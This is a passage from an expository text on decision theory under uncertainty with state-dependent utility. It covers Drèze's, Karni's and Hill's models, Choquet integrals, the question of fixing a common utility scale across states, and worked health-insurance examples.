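| (45, 25) | 0.45 and 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.47 | 0.45 and 1 | 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.67 |

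Doubling u_ill gives illness a higher utility than health under (60, 16), so the other pair of weights applies and the preference reverses. No new capacity can restore the original preferences over all acts, because the weights now switch at different acts. Ozbek concludes that a rank-dependent capacity has no stable interpretation under state-dependent utility unless the modeller can justify a common utility scale across the states.

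Timonin derived the scale from choices, using the point where the tradeoffs change abruptly. An older line of work looks for acts that are equally good in every state, called essentially constant acts, and uses them in place of the standard theory's constant acts.

### From Drèze to Hill

In Drèze's model, a person can influence which state occurs. In the earlier example, the chance of staying well is 0.8 with a careful diet and 0.6 with a careless one. A bet with utility 1 if well and 0 if ill is therefore worth 0.8, and the opposite bet is worth 0.4. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two bets the person holds. If the toss comes before the choice of diet, the person can choose the diet that suits the bet, and the prospect is worth 0.6. If it comes after the state is settled, the chance of winning is even whatever the diet, so the prospect is worth 0.5.

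Anscombe and Aumann assumed that a person is indifferent between drawing a lottery before the state is known and drawing it afterwards. In a 1987 French article, *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, Drèze assumed only that the person never strictly prefers the later draw, so information never has negative value. Drèze and Rustichini prove a general theorem under this weaker assumption in their survey for the *Handbook of Utility Theory*. The theorem allows utility to vary with the state and lets the person bring about any probability in a closed convex set.

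When one of the two acts has utility 0.5 in both states, the timing of the coin toss makes no difference. A toss between this act and the bet on health is worth 0.65 whether it comes early or late, and a toss between it and the bet on illness is worth 0.45. The essentially constant acts are those for which the timing never matters, whatever the other act. The same test identifies these acts for a person who has no influence over the states and judges each act by the least favourable probability, except that this person prefers a late toss. With the weights 0.3 and 0.4, an early toss between the two bets is worth 0.35 and a late one 0.5.

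Karni's 1993 theorem extends Savage's to state-dependent utility. It assumes that some set of acts can stand in for the constant acts and that, relative to this set, one utility function serves for all states. For example, for the person whose treatment costs 20, going from 0 to 20 adds 8 to utility in illness and 3 in health, while going from 20 to 100 adds 1 in illness and 6 in health, so bets with money prizes violate P4. But an act that gives 20 in health and, in illness, a lottery with a 1/3 chance of 100 and otherwise 0 has utility 3 in both states. If every prize is an act with equal utility in both states, the person, who thinks the states equally likely, is indifferent between betting on health and on illness whatever the stake, and P4 holds.

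Karni assumed that such a set exists. Hill (2009), in *When is there state independence?*, replaced this assumption with conditions on preferences that are necessary and sufficient for the set to exist, in both Savage's framework and Anscombe and Aumann's. A 2007 version of the paper proved the result with techniques from mathematical logic. For some preferences, no such set exists. Suppose that utility is √x in health and y/(y + 10) in illness, with no upper limit on money. Utility then grows without limit in health but stays below 1 in illness, so no pairing that matches equal steps in utility across the two states can cover every sum.

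Where a set exists, it may not be the only one. The person who bet in dollars and euros satisfied Savage's axioms in both currencies but had a different probability in each.

### Uncertain beliefs and uncertain tastes

Hill's 2019 model adds two difficulties to state-dependence, and buyers of health insurance plausibly face all three. They may know little about their chances of falling ill. They may also never have been ill in that way, and so have only a vague idea of what money would be worth to them. The value of an act is

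V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) × [min over u in υ(s) of u(f(s))].

C is a set of probabilities, and υ(s) is a set of utility functions for state s. For each state s, the person takes the lowest utility that any function in υ(s) gives to the outcome in that state. The person then takes the lowest expectation of these utilities over the probabilities in C.

Suppose that someone considers two utility functions for illness and values each option at the lower of its two expected utilities. Both functions give 0 the utility 0 and 100 the utility 1. One gives 25 the utility 0.2 and 75 the utility 0.8, and the other gives them 0.5 and 0.6. A sure 25 is then worth 0.2 and a sure 75 is worth 0.6. An even chance of the two has expected utility 0.5 under one function and 0.55 under the other, so it is worth 0.5, which is more than the average of 0.2 and 0.6. Mixing the two sums protects the person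 against being wrong about their own tastes, just as betting half on black and half on yellow protects against being wrong about Ellsberg's urn.

Hill uses Anscombe and Aumann's acts with finitely many states. Hill keeps the usual requirements of completeness, transitivity, continuity and at least one strict preference, but drops monotonicity because it would force the same tastes on every state. Hill replaces it with State Consistency, which requires that if having x in state s is at least as good as having y there, for some fixed outcomes in the other states, it remains so when those other outcomes change. Unlike Savage's P3, State Consistency does not compare states with one another.

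Although the condition is weak, it excludes some natural rules. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) modelled incomplete preferences with pairs of a probability and a utility function, where each function applies in all states. A cautious version of their rule would judge each act by the pair that gives it the lowest expected utility. Suppose a person thinks illness and health equally likely and is unsure whether company or quiet is better when ill. One utility function gives company 0.8 and quiet 0.4, and a second reverses these values. If the outcome in health has utility 0 under the first function and 1 under the second, the first gives the lower expected utility for both acts, so the person prefers company. If those utilities are swapped, the person prefers quiet. The preference in illness therefore depends on the outcome in health. Hill's rule avoids this by taking the minimum separately in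 each state.

State Consistency also excludes the extreme pessimist who looks only at the worse state. If the outcome in health is terrible, this person is indifferent between 20 and 50 in illness, but if it is good, they prefer 50. For the same reason, C may not contain both a probability that assigns zero to a state and one that assigns it a positive value. The theorem therefore does not cover someone who thinks that Ellsberg's urn may hold anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, but it does allow a range of 15 to 45.

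### Best and worst acts as a measuring rod

A best act gives, in every state, an outcome at least as good there as any other, and a worst act gives one at least as bad. These acts need not be constant, because the best or worst outcome may differ between states. Hill proves that they exist under the axioms listed so far, since the set of outcomes is compact (roughly, it has no missing end points). They are usually easy to find. With money, the best act pays the top prize in every state and the worst act pays the bottom prize. With bundles of goods, they give the most and the least of everything.

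Write h_α for the act that gives the best outcome with chance α and the worst outcome otherwise, in every state. These mixtures are the essentially constant acts of the model. Two axioms apply to them:

- Strong Uncertainty Aversion. If f is at least as good as h_β and g is at least as good as h_γ, then a mixture of f and g is at least as good as the same mixture of h_β and h_γ. So if f is worth 0.2 and g is worth 0.6, an even mixture is worth at least 0.4. Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion covers only pairs of equally good acts.
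- EC-Independence. Among acts whose outcome in each state is some mixture of the best and the worst, mixing two acts with the same h_α, in the same proportion, never changes the preference between them. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom about constant acts, with essentially constant acts in their place.

The theorem states that all these axioms hold exactly when preferences follow the formula, for a closed convex C and sets υ(s) that give h_α the same utility in every state. The proof first assigns each act f the one chance α that makes h_α as good as f. It likewise assigns each outcome in a single state the chance of that state's best outcome that is just as good. By State Consistency, this second measure does not depend on the other states. Strong Uncertainty Aversion makes both measures concave, meaning that the value of a mixture is never below the mixture of the values. At each point,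 a concave function equals the lowest of the linear functions that touch it from above. For one state, these linear functions are expected utilities, which give υ(s). For whole acts, they are weights on the states plus a constant. EC-Independence requires the constant to be zero and the weights to add up to 1, which gives C.

C is unique. The sets υ(s) are unique up to a common scale and origin if they contain no superfluous functions. In the method of Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, the utilities share a scale but each state has its own origin. Here the worst act also fixes a common origin across states.

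### The state-dependent Choquet model

If the person's tastes are precise, each state s has one utility function u_s, and Hill's rule is the minimum of Σ p(s)u_s(f(s)) over the probabilities p in C. Hill believes this to be the first uncertainty-averse representation with an ordinary state-dependent utility. If C is the core of a convex capacity, the set of probabilities that give every event at least the weight the capacity assigns it, this minimum is the Choquet integral of the utilities u_s(f(s)). The earlier proof for a single utility function still applies, because it uses only one number per state, whichever function that number comes from.

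The person with u_well(x) = x/100, u_ill(y) = √y/10 and the weights 0.3 and 0.4 is of this kind. C contains every probability of being well from 0.3 to 0.6. An observer can find all of this with a roulette wheel:

- Fix any payment in health and ask what chance of 100 in illness, with 0 otherwise, is as good as 36 in illness. The answer is 0.6, so u_ill(36) = 0.6.
- Ask what chance of 100, whatever the state, is as good as 100 if well and 0 if ill. The answer is 0.3, which is ν(well). The opposite bet gives ν(ill) = 0.4.

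Without insurance this person has (100, 36), with utilities 1 and 0.6 and a value of 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72. If an insurer exchanges money between the states one for one, the person can have equal payments of 68. These have utilities of 0.68 if well and about 0.82 if ill, and the value is about 0.74. The best choice is about 77 if well and 59 if ill. Both payments have a utility of about 0.77, which is also the value of the act. As in Timonin's model, the person chooses an act at the kink. Here the kink consists of the acts (x, y) with y = x²/100, such as (50, 25), (60, 36) and (80, 64). The only constant acts on this curve are (0, 0) and (100, 100).

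When a capacity is not convex, the Choquet integral of an act can be lower than the act's lowest expected utility over the core. Suppose there are three states, "well", "mildly ill" and "gravely ill", and each state alone has the weight 0.1 and each pair 0.6. The weights of two overlapping pairs add up to 1.2, more than the 1.1 that convexity allows. An act with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 in these states has the Choquet integral 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. In the core no state has a probability above 0.4, and the lowest expected utility of the act is 0.4, so the Choquet rule is more cautious here.

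The person with these weights also breaks the axioms. A bet on "not gravely ill" and a bet on "not mildly ill" are worth 0.6 each, but an even mixture of them has utilities 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and is worth only 0.55. Ozbek proves that the Choquet integral is concave exactly when the capacity is convex, so some mixture fails in this way whenever the capacity is not convex. If the weights of "well" and "ill" add up to more than 1, the core is empty.

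Essentially constant acts can still fix the scale in such cases. Ozbek points out that a proof for a common utility function also works for the state-dependent utilities u_s(f(s)), if the scale is fixed and every combination of utilities is available. Every combination is available on Hill's scale because utilities run from 0 to 1 in every state. One can then replace Strong Uncertainty Aversion with Schmeidler's comonotonic independence, imposed on the utilities, and the capacity need not be convex.

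### Convention or testable claim

All of this depends on assigning the best outcome the same utility in every state, and doing the same for the worst. This assumption is harmless if it only fixes a unit of measurement, but it may be false if it is a claim about the person.

When C contains a single probability, that probability is a convention, because changing the probabilities can always offset rescaling one state's utility. Karni's draft *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that no axiom of Savage's implies that constant acts have constant utility, so nobody can test whether the probabilities in Savage's theorem are the person's beliefs.

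The difficulty is older than Savage. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey proposed measuring beliefs by choices and assumed an "ethically neutral" event, one that the person does not mind either way. Some followers define such an event by choices: for any two prizes, the person does not care which one comes with the event and which with its absence. Baccelli shows that neither version helps. As with the dollar bets, such choices also fit probabilities other than one half. Also requiring that the person be indifferent to the event itself assumes what the choices were meant to establish.

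With several probabilities the assumption has consequences that an observer can check. Take a person with the same weights, 0.3 and 0.4, and the same u_well, but with u_ill(y) = 0.3 + √y/20. Utility in illness now runs only from 0.3 to 0.8, so the worst outcome is better in illness than in health, and the best outcome is less good. This person's choices contradict Strong Uncertainty Aversion:

- The act (65, 1) has utilities 0.65 and 0.35 and the value 0.44.
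- A 40% chance of 100 in both states has utilities 0.4 and 0.5 and also the value 0.44.
- Mix each of them evenly with a sure 100. The first mixture is worth 0.65, and the second, which is a 70% chance of 100 in both states, is worth 0.665.

The axiom requires the first mixture to be at least as good as the second. The person prefers the second because an even mixture of a 40% chance and a sure 100 crosses the kink and therefore hedges, whereas the mixtures h_α should never hedge. Choosing other best and worst acts would not help, since all best acts are equally good, as are all worst acts. Timonin's model describes this person. For two states with one utility function each, Hill's model is the special case of Timonin's in which the utilities have the same range in both states, a condition that a person can fail to satisfy.

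Baccelli's theorem rules out rival scales only when there are at least as many linearly independent probability distributions as states. His example of a failure has three states and the distributions (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4). The probability of state 2 varies, but state 3 is always three times as likely as state 1. The distributions (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) lead to the same choices if the utilities in the three states are multiplied by 1/2, 1 and 3/2. States 1 and 3 are then equally likely, and the same prize is worth three times as much in state 3 as in state 1. Uncertainty about the probability of state 2 fixes its utility scale relative to the other two states taken together, but the ratio between the scales of states 1 and 3 remains a convention.

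A second, more troubling limit is that the model can give a precise answer that is wrong. Suppose that Mr. Smith's utility runs from 1 to 2 if his wife lives and from 0 to 0.1 if she dies, and that he considers every probability from 0.3 to 0.6 that she lives. He is always better off if she lives, so he always uses the lowest probability, 0.3. Winning the top prize adds 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to the value of an act if she lives and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if she dies. His choices are additive and satisfy all of Hill's axioms. The theorem therefore gives a single probability that she will live, 0.3/0.37 or about 0.81, which lies outside the true C and shows none of his uncertainty.

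Baccelli also sets aside models with several utility functions. It remains open how much of the common utility scale can be confirmed from choices when tastes are imprecise.

### Variations on the model

Hill treats the formula as a kit, in which adding or dropping an axiom removes or loosens one part:

| Change to the axioms | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|
| Add monotonicity | The same set of utility functions in every state |
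| Add independence for the outcomes within each state | One utility function for each state |
| Add independence for acts that pay mixtures of the best and worst outcomes | One probability |
| Drop EC-Independence | The lowest value of a × (expected utility) + b, where a and b may depend on the probability |

The changes can be combined in any way, and adding the first three gives SEU. The last row covers most uncertainty-averse models in the literature. With a = 1 and b a penalty that grows as p departs from a reference probability, it includes models of a person who fears that the reference is wrong. With b = 0, it includes models of a person who trusts some probabilities more than others. This approach gives state-dependent versions of all these models. Strong Uncertainty Aversion can also be weakened to Schmeidler's original axiom, but the representation is then no longer a simple minimum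 over utility functions.

Under expected utility, monotonicity is equivalent to requiring that the ranking of outcomes be the same in every state, whatever happens in the other states. With imprecise beliefs and tastes, this requirement is stronger than monotonicity, which has to be combined with State Consistency to imply it.

### Comparing two people

Economists usually call one person more averse to uncertainty than another if, whenever the first prefers an uncertain act to a constant one, the second does too. Constant acts can't serve as the benchmark when their value varies with the state. Hill replaces them with h_α and allows the best and worst acts to differ between people.

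Suppose Anna's set of probabilities of being healthy runs from 0.3 to 0.6, and Ben's from 0.4 to 0.5. An act that gives the best outcome with chance 0.7 if well and 0.2 if ill is worth 0.35 to Anna and 0.40 to Ben. Hill proves that Ben values every act of this kind at least as highly as Anna does exactly when his set lies inside hers. This comparison does not restrict their utilities for money, so Ben may need an expensive treatment when ill and Anna none. A second comparison ranks their tastes by comparing single outcomes with chances of the best outcome in the same state. Anna is the more cautious if her lowest utility for each outcome in each state is no higher than Ben's. Comparing all acts ranks beliefs and tastes together, provided that Ben's best act is also a best act for Anna.

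People's tastes can become more precise while their beliefs become less so. Hill imagines a region that has its first natural disaster, a hurricane. The inhabitants now know what life after a hurricane is like, but they no longer know whether to expect another. Suppose that before the storm they put its probability between 0.01 and 0.02, and that insurance raises the lowest utility they can imagine after a hurricane from 0.2 to 0.5. At the highest probability they consider, the cover raises expected utility by 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. After the storm the range is 0.01 to 0.1, and they have learned that life without cover has utility 0.4, not 0.2, so the gain is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The change in beliefs alone would have raised the gain to 0.03, and the change in tastes alone would have lowered it to 0.002. An economist who saw only the modest rise in demand and attributed it to just one of these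 changes would badly misjudge the size or direction of that change.

The same question arises in finance, where shares have earned more than standard models can explain. Some economists attribute these high returns to imprecise beliefs and others to state-dependent utility. A model with both could show how much each contributes, though Hill does not estimate one.

### Other approaches

Drèze (2018), in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, returned to SEU and to using actions and observations to separate probabilities from units of utility. Ozbek's 2026 model takes the common scale as given.

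In *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*, Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank test part of the assumption directly. Their principle requires that an outcome halfway between two others in utility, as measured by bets on one event, is also halfway when measured by bets on another. For standard preferences, the principle identifies utility and beliefs, though the beliefs may be non-additive. The person with u_well(x) = x/100 and u_ill(y) = √y/10 fails the test, because halfway between 0 and 100 is 50 in health and 25 in illness. Someone who values every sum half as much in illness passes, because halving a utility function leaves its midpoints unchanged.
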